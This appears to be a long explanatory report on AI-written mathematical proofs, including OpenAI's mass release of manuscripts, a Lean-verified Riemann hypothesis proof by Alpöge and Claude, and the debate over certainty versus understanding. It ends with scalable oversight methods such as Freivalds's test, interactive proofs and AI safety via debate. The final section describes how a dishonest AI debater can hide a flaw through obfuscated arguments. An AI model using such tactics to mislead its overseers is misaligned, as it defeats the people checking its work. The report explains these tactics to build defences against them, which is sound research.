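The pair held back a fourth result, about a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, because Lean had not finished verifying it. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that authors now use Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Such a time stamp is better than a bare announcement because anyone can check it, but it lets authors postpone the explanation that referees and readers need.

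On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a Navier–Stokes result that Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. The obvious way to strengthen OpenAI's theorem would be to remove the force, which would show that A is false. Understanding AI describes the result in only one sentence and does not say whether they removed the force.

### 722 manuscripts at once

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October. Understanding AI counts 706 results. Buzzard says on Xena that around 45% of the papers have Lean code, which would be about 325, but he also counts 290 such theorems, which would be 40%. Excluding the 38 or so papers whose code omits the main theorem leaves roughly 250 to 290, or 35% to 40% of the total.

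The other 60% or more need human readers. At the rate of the First Proof referees, the roughly 430 papers without code would take about 650 days of expert time, or three years of work for one person. In practice it would take many people, because no one is an expert in all the fields, and some of the papers may be much longer than 12 pages.

Three papers have been withdrawn because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is what one would expect if Lean catches such errors, but three cases are too few to show much. The error rate for the other papers is unknown, since nobody has read them all. In mid-November, Buzzard's four questions were still unanswered for many of the papers with Lean code, though he had no reason to expect any of the code to fail.

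### What to check first

With this many papers, reviewers have to choose which to check first, and they choose largely by fame. Mathematicians compiled OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code within two weeks, while many of the 722 papers still await a first outside check. First Proof's editors were more deliberate, asking the problem setters for a quick opinion of each solution and then assigning a third referee to the more intricate ones.

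The faults that referees found suggest an order for reading a single paper. It makes sense to start with the statement, because a minute's reading can reveal that a proof addresses the wrong problem or that the Lean code proves only a corollary. The step that experts know to be difficult and any appeal to "standard arguments" come next, followed by the cited papers, which may not support the claims they are cited for. The long routine passages can come last, although they are the easiest to read and often look the most convincing.

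A model grader can help sort proofs, provided that nobody treats its approval as final. If it reports a specific error, a person can quickly check that step, but the reader learns much less when it reports none.

### What has changed in refereeing

First Proof has gone furthest in adapting refereeing to AI-written proofs. It gives its referees research funding, brings them together for two days instead of waiting months for reports, and publishes the reports alongside the AI systems' logs and costs. Since October it has scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof can still get a bad mark for failing to credit its sources. This process works for ten problems with known answers, but it would be hard to extend to hundreds of papers on open questions.

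It is less clear what journals and arXiv, the main server for mathematical preprints, have changed. Their usual filters work partly because papers take effort to write. Someone who has spent a year on a paper has much more reason to check it before submitting than someone who can generate another in an hour.

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a statement criticizing "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Ten days later, OpenAI announced an independent advisory group, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, to help review and publish new results. But OpenAI said the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue mathematics, and the 722 manuscripts came out about two weeks later. The group may help reviewers decide what to read first, but it has no authority to limit how much they receive.

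## How was a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis accepted?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable version. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib declared the proof correct. Nobody had read it through, and Alpöge did not claim to understand all of it.

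### What the hypothesis says about primes

Primes become rarer among larger numbers. Carl Friedrich Gauss found that near a large number t, about one number in log t is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/log t for the numbers up to a million gives an estimate of about 78,627 primes. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) gives the true count as 78,498, which is 129 lower. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large this error can get.

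In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the error to the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ⋯

The function is also a product with one factor for each prime, so it contains information about the primes. The series has a finite value only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but the function has a standard extension to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that these other points all have real part 1/2.

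Each of those other zeros adds a wave to the error in the count of primes up to x. If the zero has real part σ, its wave grows roughly like x^σ. A zero with real part σ always has a partner with real part 1 − σ. So if any zero were off the line, one of the two waves would grow faster than √x.

Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error is less than √x · log x/(8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. At a million, this limit is about 550, and the actual error is 129. The limit would also hold for numbers so large that no computer could count the primes up to them.

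### What Alpöge published

Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website with links to 14 compressed archives. The archives contained 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

Alpöge wrote in the note that a full write-up would be unreadable, and that his attempt at one had reached more than 250,000 pages. Several newspapers repeated that figure as fact. He later said it was a joke and apologized for the confusion. He also conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles" (Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*).

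The announcement came in the week Anthropic's shares started trading. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied that it had a cynical explanation. Outsiders had good reason to be suspicious, because the company stood to gain from the claim and few people had expected a proof so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035.

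### Alpöge's account of the method

Alpöge says the proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov worked on a simpler version of the problem, which asks how many solutions an equation can have in a finite number system. He built a polynomial that has every solution as a repeated root. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is a root ten times over, there can be at most 100 solutions.

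Calculus makes repeated roots easy to detect, because the derivative is also zero at them. Whole numbers have no derivative, so Alpöge needed a substitute. He says he found one in a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one automorphic form into another with different symmetries. Claude then suggested using about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, or about 1,000 when X is a million.

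The note includes a timeline that Claude compiled. The first entry, for 6 October, is a "Stepanov determinant". Mowshowitz attributes this entry to OpenAI, which released its 722 manuscripts that day. The last entry, for 16 November, is the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

Alpöge says he chose the setting and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms (IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026)). He based his description of Claude's parts on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The Lean code does not show who had which idea, and Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude. But his account does not obviously flatter him, since he admits to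 understanding less than Claude.

### The checks of 20 and 21 November

Kevin Buzzard had published four questions about Lean proofs eight days earlier, and volunteers used them as a checklist. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his own checks, and his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records most of the results by 22:05 UTC on the day of the announcement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, answers Buzzard's questions in order.

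**Is it the right statement?** Alpöge and Claude used Mathlib's one-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which Sutherland reproduces in his log, instead of writing their own. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a complex number s has real part 1/2 if it is a zero of the zeta function, is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and is not 1. The definition excludes 1 because Lean requires functions to return a value everywhere, even though the zeta function has none at 1.

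Using Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis prevents an author, human or AI, from proving a convenient misstatement. Mathlib's definition of the zeta function could still be wrong, but it had already had some testing. Loeffler and Stoll described this part of the library in a refereed paper, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof. They also used it to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that the sequence 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes. Head Topics reports that Sutherland used Alpöge's theorem to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

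All 175,187 files compiled without an error on Sutherland's machine, and by the next day dozens of people had reported the same. This rules out broken or missing files, and a result that can be reproduced only on the author's computer. Sutherland also found that his compiled copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had changed the meaning of a symbol in it.

**Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independently written tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, checked that the theorem in Alpöge's code had the same statement. This rules out a theorem with the right name but a weaker meaning. The list of axioms used in the proof contained only Lean's three standard ones, so the proof had no added axioms and no unfinished steps marked `sorry`.

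**Is the proof valid?** This is where several kernels come in. A single kernel may have a soundness bug, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had shown in July. The volunteers therefore ran different kernels on an exported record of the proof, where malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Sutherland's results were:

| Check | Result by 22:05 UTC on 20 November |
|---|---|
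| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda, whole export | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche, newest version, whole export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all files, five of them after he raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean | Declined to give a verdict |
| Official kernel, whole export | Still running |
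| comparator, from start to finish | Still running; statements and axioms had passed |

The two kernels that declined were older versions that did not support one kind of type definition in the proof; they had not found a mistake. The joint statement lists con-ron among the kernels that checked the export, so somebody presumably ran a newer version. Con-leche and con-ron matter because they come with formal proofs of their own reliability.

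The joint statement also lists the official kernel, although Sutherland's run of it on the full export was still unfinished on 22 November, according to iXBT.com's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), as was his full comparator run. The official kernel can use only one processor thread, and other people may have finished sooner. It would have been better to say whose runs had finished. But the same kernel had already accepted every file separately, and two other kernels had accepted the whole export, so the unfinished runs were not a strong reason for doubt.

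Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Claude had written con-leche, so a critic could reasonably ask for evidence less dependent on Claude. Nanoda provides it, and dozens of people had reproduced the same export file. Sutherland also published the files with digital fingerprints, so anyone with about 50 GB of memory and a many-core machine can repeat the con-leche check in a few minutes.

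### What the theorems cover

Alpöge's main file has five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and another is the same claim about all Dirichlet L-functions. These are series such as

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + ⋯

which mathematicians use to count primes with a particular remainder. In this one, the signs depend on whether a number leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Many theorems in number theory assume the generalized hypothesis for these functions, and would no longer need that assumption.

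The joint statement covers only the original hypothesis. Sutherland checked all five theorems, but he warns that "GRH" here refers only to Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge expects a further extension with more time. On 29 November the start-up Axiom announced a version for the zeta functions of some other number systems. It assumes three published theorems, and an independent check the next day found no other added axioms (Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*).

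### A human draft on the same day

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. He wanted to prove the hypothesis for Hecke L-functions, a family that includes Dirichlet's, so his aim was broader than Alpöge's theorem.

Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral supervisor, had been reading the manuscript for months. He and Masullo had planned another year of revision before showing it to more specialists. Conrad told the press that the proof was credible and had no major gaps, but Masullo said the paper was "in no way" ready for submission. The manuscript, which Masullo calls *The Music of the Primes*, is unfinished. Page 522 still has a note to state and prove the main theorems about the location of the zeros, according to Rzeczpospolita's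 *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*.

About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of various AI models. He said these had to be resolved, and iXBT.com's *Гипотезу Римана попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день* (2026) reports that he would not vouch even for the strategy. By late November mathematicians were still working through the draft. The problems may be repairable, as most gaps in proofs are, and nobody appears to have shown that the approach fails. But the proof's main theorems are missing, so readers cannot yet judge it.

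### Why a day was enough

Alpöge's case had nearly everything that makes a referee cautious. The result was much stronger than expected, he could not explain parts of it, and there was no prose to search for a weak point. If he had posted 1,000 pages of prose under the same conditions, mathematicians would probably have spent months or years checking them.

Lean let mathematicians decide whether the theorem was true without first following the argument. They only had to understand the one-line statement and the definitions behind it, which experts had done long before. Computers checked the rest, and volunteers could repeat the check without knowing any number theory or waiting for one another. Nobody had to ask Alpöge what he meant by a step, whereas the dispute over the abc conjecture has lasted for years because people cannot agree on what one step means.

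The tools were also ready, but only just. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that he started work on con-leche during a summer of leave, in response to the bugs in Lean's kernel. He says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. He first tried to build a checker that justified every step in set theory, but it was too slow. If Alpöge had published in July, several kernels would have been available, but none with a finished proof of consistency.

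Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, which presumably made the proof easier to accept, but this cannot be the main reason because Masullo's draft had the same advantage. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said on the first day that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of Alpöge's proof (Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*), whereas the referees of the Kepler conjecture's proof had needed years to become 99% certain. Maynard's remaining worry was whether the code proved the right statement, and the checks soon addressed that.

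Understanding AI writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. It omits another possibility, a mistake in Mathlib's definitions, though such a mistake now seems very unlikely. As of 1 December, nobody had documented a serious error in the proof.

### From Lean to a readable argument

After accepting the theorem, mathematicians still had to work out how the proof works. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Alpöge says he intends to learn the argument and write it up properly.

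Others began shortening the proof without Alpöge. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a 76,000-line version that keeps all five theorems and has passed independent checks. They also produced a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Alpöge had suspected that much of the original code was unnecessary, and the shorter version showed that more than 99% of it was.

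Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. It connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and constructs objects that must be divisible by a very large number but cannot be very large. In the simplest case, a whole number divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 can only be 0. This approach resembles Stepanov's method of forcing too many roots on a polynomial, which gives some support to Alpöge's account of the proof's origin.

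There are also two attempts at a full text, a 1,687-page one from a project called rh-lean-roadmap and a 1,155-page one by Bartosz Naskręcki. AI systems did much of the writing, and Root.cz reports that no independent person had reviewed either in full. A mistake in these texts would not affect the Lean proof, but it could mislead people trying to learn from them.

### The Clay Institute's rules

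The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny afterward, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Nobody has yet published a conventional paper, so the institute cannot consider an award before December 2028 if the current rules apply.

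The institute has shown some flexibility about the form of publication. It offered Grigori Perelman the prize in 2010 for the Poincaré conjecture, even though he had never submitted his papers to a journal, but by then other people had written out his argument and published it. Another question is how much credit Alpöge should get for a proof in which an AI system supplied crucial steps. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). He called the announcement historic and expects understanding the proof to take time.

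## Is a verified proof worth having if nobody understands it?

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem within a day, before they could explain how its proof works. A proof makes people certain that a statement is true, but mathematicians usually also expect it to explain why and to provide methods they can use on other problems. Proofs that people wrote and read often provided all three. In 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs that provided certainty and little else, and mathematicians argued over how much such proofs were worth.

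### Certainty, explanation and method

The formula 1 + 2 + ⋯ + n = n(n + 1)/2 has two well-known proofs, one of which uses induction. The formula is right for n = 1. If it is right for some n, adding n + 1 to both sides gives (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 on the right, so it is also right for n + 1, and therefore for every positive whole number.

The other proof puts the sum above a reversed copy of itself. For n = 4:

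1 + 2 + 3 + 4
4 + 3 + 2 + 1

Each of the four columns adds up to 5, so twice the sum is 4 × 5. In general there are n columns that each add up to n + 1.

Both proofs make the formula certain. But induction only works once somebody has guessed the formula, while the pairing shows where it comes from. The pairing also works for any evenly spaced numbers. For 5 + 8 + 11 + 14, each column adds up to 19, so the sum is 4 × 19/2 = 38.

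The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, and that changing the property produces related theorems. Here the property is even spacing. Another philosopher, Marc Lange, argued in 2009 that proofs by induction generally do not explain. If an induction starting from 1 explained why the formula holds for 5, then an induction starting from 5 and working in both directions would explain why it holds for 1, and two facts cannot explain each other. A critic can reject this argument by denying that the two inductions explain equally well.

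For a long time, most philosophers of mathematics were more interested in how people can know anything about abstract objects than in understanding and explanation. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) quotes Paolo Mancosu, who in 2008 called on them to study those as well.

### Thurston's argument

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, made the best-known case for understanding in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and treats proving theorems as only part of the answer. He compares a pile of theorems to a printout of the first 10,000 primes, which people new to computers often make and then find they did not want.

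William Thurston thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about the proof and came instead from people wanting to understand it. He was only partly right, since Robertson and colleagues wrote their new proof after giving up on checking the old one.

Thurston's main evidence is his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped entering it. He thought the subject still had good questions, and he blamed his papers for assuming background that few readers had. He also thought he had misjudged his colleagues by giving them only answers, when they wanted to understand things for themselves and get credit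 for theorems.

When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he wrote notes to try to convey how he actually thought, and mailed them to about 1,200 people.

Thurston was also defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized him in print for a "grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints". According to *Mathematical Illustration*, people who quote Thurston often forget this context. Jaffe and Quinn warned in their reply, *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* (1994), that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience.

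One of Thurston's examples supports their caution. He wrote that experts quickly came to believe Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. He submitted the essay in October 1993, while the proof still had a gap, so any expert who thought it was complete was wrong, even though the strategy was right.

Thurston called formalization with proof assistants a "very worthwhile project" and expected it to clarify mathematics. But he considered formal proofs "mostly irrelevant" for the time being, because mathematicians already had good ways of checking each other's work. That reason is less convincing now that people no longer write all the proofs.

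### What certainty is good for

Someone who needs a theorem as one step in another argument may not need to know why it is true. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for prime numbers, but had to assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis to prove that it always works. To test a number n, it tries small numbers in turn to find one that shows n is composite. Eric Bach later proved that if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, every odd composite n has such a number no larger than 2(log n)². For a number of 100 digits, this means at most about 106,000 trials. Alpöge's Lean code proves the hypothesis for these functions, which makes Miller's assumption a theorem even if nobody understands the code.

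Certainty can also stop people from wasting time trying to prove something false. The Mertens conjecture, from 1897, would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, so it was tempting to try to prove it. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele used a large computer calculation to show that it is false. They did not find a number for which it fails, but people could stop looking for a proof.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. Building on machine-written proofs that software has verified therefore gives them more tools without taking any away, in his view, and he calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Nguyen works for a company that builds proof-writing systems, but his description of how mathematicians use theorems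 agrees with what Geist and colleagues reported in 2010.

But a theorem whose proof nobody understands can be used only as it stands. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved, assuming a Riemann hypothesis, that for infinitely many primes p the decimal expansion of 1/p takes as long as possible to repeat. (For example, 1/7 = 0.142857142857… repeats after six digits, the maximum for 7.) His assumption concerns functions that Alpöge's theorem does not cover. A mathematician normally has to understand a proof to extend it to new functions. An AI system might extend the proof without anyone understanding it, as Axiom's version for some other number systems suggests, but then people would depend on the system for every variation.

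### The Fields medallists' statement

Mathematicians had wanted insight from the Navier–Stokes problem as well as an answer. Tristan Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would probably give them "a new toolkit to understand complicated solutions to fluids". James Maynard said it had so far been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or connect its ideas to anything else, but he thought it could advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

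On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists, including Deligne, Maynard, Scholze, Tao and Viazovska, published a joint statement, which Tao posted on his blog (2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They argue that solving a famous problem used to require new ideas, so a solution was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then study the solution, simplify it and eventually put it in textbooks. AI companies, which use the same problems as benchmarks, can now get the solution without the insight. The medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy a source of new ideas.

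They also worry about students, who develop skills by working on problems. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist who chose not to sign, gives a good example of this. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He took the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

| | |
|---|---|
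| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences again | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

He did not prove the theorem, but discovered that the nth powers always end in n!, which is 6 for cubes.

By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed. Critics mostly accepted that understanding matters but doubted that the profession had acted on that belief. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, points out in Proofs and Prompts that departments count papers and citations, so it would be strange to blame machines for getting good at what universities reward. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, says that mathematicians have not nurtured students and ideas with the care the medallists describe. These criticisms of mathematicians are fair, but they do not answer the medallists' argument. If universities already reward the wrong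 thing, a machine that produces much more of it makes the problem worse.

The Economist, in an article republished as Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, objects that it is hard to argue the extra knowledge leaves humanity worse off. One possible reply is that Thurston proved true and important theorems about foliations, but people left the subject anyway. Something similar may be starting now. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, says in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* that OpenAI's model "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt. The Riemann proof, however, has so far drawn people in, and within days several groups had started working to explain it.

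### Formalizing all of mathematics

OpenAI's release of hundreds of manuscripts in October prompted calls to formalize the whole of mathematics. Avigad and colleagues, seven experienced Lean users, would also like almost every definition, theorem and proof to have a formal version. But they think that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all", and that doing the work badly could set the field back decades.

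Their best evidence is what happened to Gauss's proof about sphere packing in dimension 8. The original team tried to clean up the code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and decided to throw it away and write its own, still with a lot of help from AI. The team lost time, but its decision shows that people can discard bad code. A bad library would be worse than none only if it discouraged people from writing a good one. Avigad and colleagues fear this, and Thurston's account suggests that few people will spend years on a careful formalization if somebody else already has the credit for the theorem.

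They want a large, well-organized library that people and AI systems can both use. An AI system would write formal proofs as it worked and check each with Lean, so it could drop bad reasoning immediately. People would use the library to look for generalizations and for connections between fields. They also want AI companies to work with researchers. They praise OpenAI's result on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's result on the density of zeta zeros because mathematicians learned from both and built on them.

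Organizing such a library is an old problem. Buzzard (2020) quoted Freek Wiedijk's observation that some formal libraries had many contributors and others had good organization, but none had both. AI agents have made contributors plentiful, so organization is now the hard part. Axiom's version of the Stacks Project will be a good test of whether agents can do it well. Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, told Mehta that one of the company's Lean experts had taught the agents a human sense of taste, which they later picked up on their own. Geometers who try to use the library will be better placed than the company to judge whether the agents have that taste.

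### Can understanding come later?

Mathematicians have often come to understand a theorem only after somebody found a better proof. One example concerns infinite lists of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃, …, each either 1 or −1. You can add up the terms in order, or every second term, or every third, and so on, stopping wherever you like. Paul Erdős conjectured that for every such list, some of these sums are as far from 0 as you like.

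It is easy to show that no list of 12 terms keeps every sum between −1 and 1. Each sum would have to be 0 after an even number of terms, so its terms must cancel in pairs. Suppose x₁ is 1. Then x₂ = −1, x₄ = 1, x₃ = −1, x₆ = 1, x₅ = −1, x₁₀ = 1 and x₉ = −1. The sum of every third term requires x₁₂ to be 1, but the sum of every second term requires it to be −1. If x₁ is −1, all the signs are reversed and the same contradiction follows.

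This argument gives no idea of what happens when the limit is 2. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a computer to show that no list of 1,161 terms stays within that limit. Their proof was a 13-gigabyte file, and it gave no idea of what happens when the limit is 3.

In 2015 Terence Tao proved the conjecture for every limit in a paper of about 30 pages, which relied on a second paper. He built on an online collaboration that had reduced the problem to sequences in which the term at position mn is the product of the terms at positions m and n. Tao showed that the sums of such a sequence could stay small only if it closely resembled a repeating pattern, and that even then the sums eventually grow. His proof explains why no limit works, and mathematicians have used its methods on other problems. But he found it through a different argument, not by compressing the 13-gigabyte proof.

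Working through an existing proof can also help people understand it. Scholze wrote in 2021 that when he asked for help with the Liquid Tensor Experiment, he did not understand why his own argument worked. While others were formalizing it, he realized that the key was turning a problem about non-convex shapes into one about convex shapes. Commelin also found a much simpler replacement for one of the proof's most advanced ingredients. These insights came from questions people asked while formalizing the proof, and nobody has to ask such questions if an AI system formalizes a proof overnight.

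AI systems can at least make a formal proof shorter. This is safe because Lean can recheck the proof after every cut. But a shorter proof is not always clearer, since a tactic such as `linarith` can replace several readable steps with one word.

An AI system can also explain a proof in ordinary prose, but Lean does not check whether the explanation matches the formal proof. Avigad and colleagues report that many of the written proofs in OpenAI's October release "diverge in subtle or significant ways" from their Lean versions, though they give no count.

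For example, the Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even adds m and n. Someone could explain the theorem with a proof by induction, which would be valid but would not be the proof Lean checked. An explanation that multiplied m and n would be wrong, even though the theorem is true.

There are several ways to test an explanation:

- **Match the steps.** Link each claim in the text to a theorem in the code, and have people compare the two statements.
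- **Remove a step.** If the text calls a lemma essential, replace the lemma's proof with `sorry` and list the axioms of the main theorem. If `sorryAx` does not appear, the main proof never used the lemma. If it does appear, the proof used the lemma, but perhaps only for something trivial.
- **Rebuild the proof.** Give the text to somebody who has not seen the code and ask them to formalize it. If they succeed without inventing major steps, the text contains a real proof, though possibly a different one.
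- **Try a related problem.** Give the explanation to one group of mathematicians and only the theorem to another, then see which group does better on a problem that needs similar ideas.

The last test comes closest to measuring what Thurston cared about. An explanation of a different valid proof could pass it, and most mathematicians would probably be happy with that explanation instead.

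## Which of these lessons apply to AI claims outside mathematics?

Mathematicians could accept the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Alpöge or Anthropic, because the claim fitted on one line and software could check the proof. Researchers in scalable oversight study how people can judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. They would like people to be able to accept code, scientific findings and advice without having to trust the source. Many of their methods assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one, but whether it is depends on the kind of claim.

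### Checking a product without repeating it

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, by the textbook method takes 1,000 multiplications for each of the million entries in the result, or a billion in all. Suppose a computer we don't trust returns a matrix C as the product of A and B. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test whether C = AB without repeating the calculation.

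We choose a list r of 1,000 numbers, each randomly 0 or 1. We multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare the final list with C times r. If C = AB, the two lists are always equal. Each of these three products takes a million multiplications, so one test takes three million.

For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose C has 51 in place of 50. There are four possible lists:

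| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

Half of the lists reveal the error, and at least half will do so for a wrong matrix of any size. If every number in r is fixed except the one that multiplies a wrong entry, changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the gap between A(Br) and Cr in that entry's row, so the gap cannot be zero both times. Each test therefore misses an error with a probability of at most 1/2, and the probability that 20 tests all miss it is at most 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 tests take 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the billion needed to multiply the matrices directly. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the share falls to 0.6%.

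Recalculating 20 random entries would take even less computation, but it would find a single wrong entry only once in 50,000 attempts. Freivalds's test is more likely to catch the error because every entry can affect the result. As long as we choose r after receiving C, we don't need to trust the computer. If r were known in advance, someone could program the computer to return a wrong matrix that passes.

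Lean checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. But First Proof's referees found that a proof in ordinary prose can take experts much longer to check than an AI system took to write it. Even in mathematics, checking is easy only once somebody has put the argument into a form designed for checking.

### Questioning a stronger prover

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover with much more. Suppose the prover claims that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the vertices turns one into the other. The verifier may be unable to work this out for large graphs, but it can secretly pick one of the two at random, randomly relabel its vertices, and ask the prover which graph it started from. If the graphs are different, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and its chance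 of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

An interactive proof is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It is sound if no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Unlike a Lean proof, an interactive proof convinces only the verifier who asked the questions, because anyone else would have to consider whether the prover and verifier had agreed on the answers beforehand.

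AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a second prover to argue against the first, with a person as the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a long piece of code, and a second claims that one of its functions returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that uses a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the installed version differs from the documentation. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed. If each round narrows the dispute to a tenth of its size, six rounds reduce a million steps to one.

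This works only if an honest critic can find the faulty part. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can tell from a fast test that the claim is false. But the dishonest one can divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. To show which of these claims is false, the critic would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It has also come up unplanned in experiments.

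Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution lets the critic express doubt without locating the fault. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into parts, and the critic, Bob, estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice picks a part where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen part, and a person judges the final part. Alice is rewarded according to how far off Bob was, if she was right about the direction. If one of ten parts contains a hidden flaw, Bob can give each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will probably pick a true part, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by about one percentage point.

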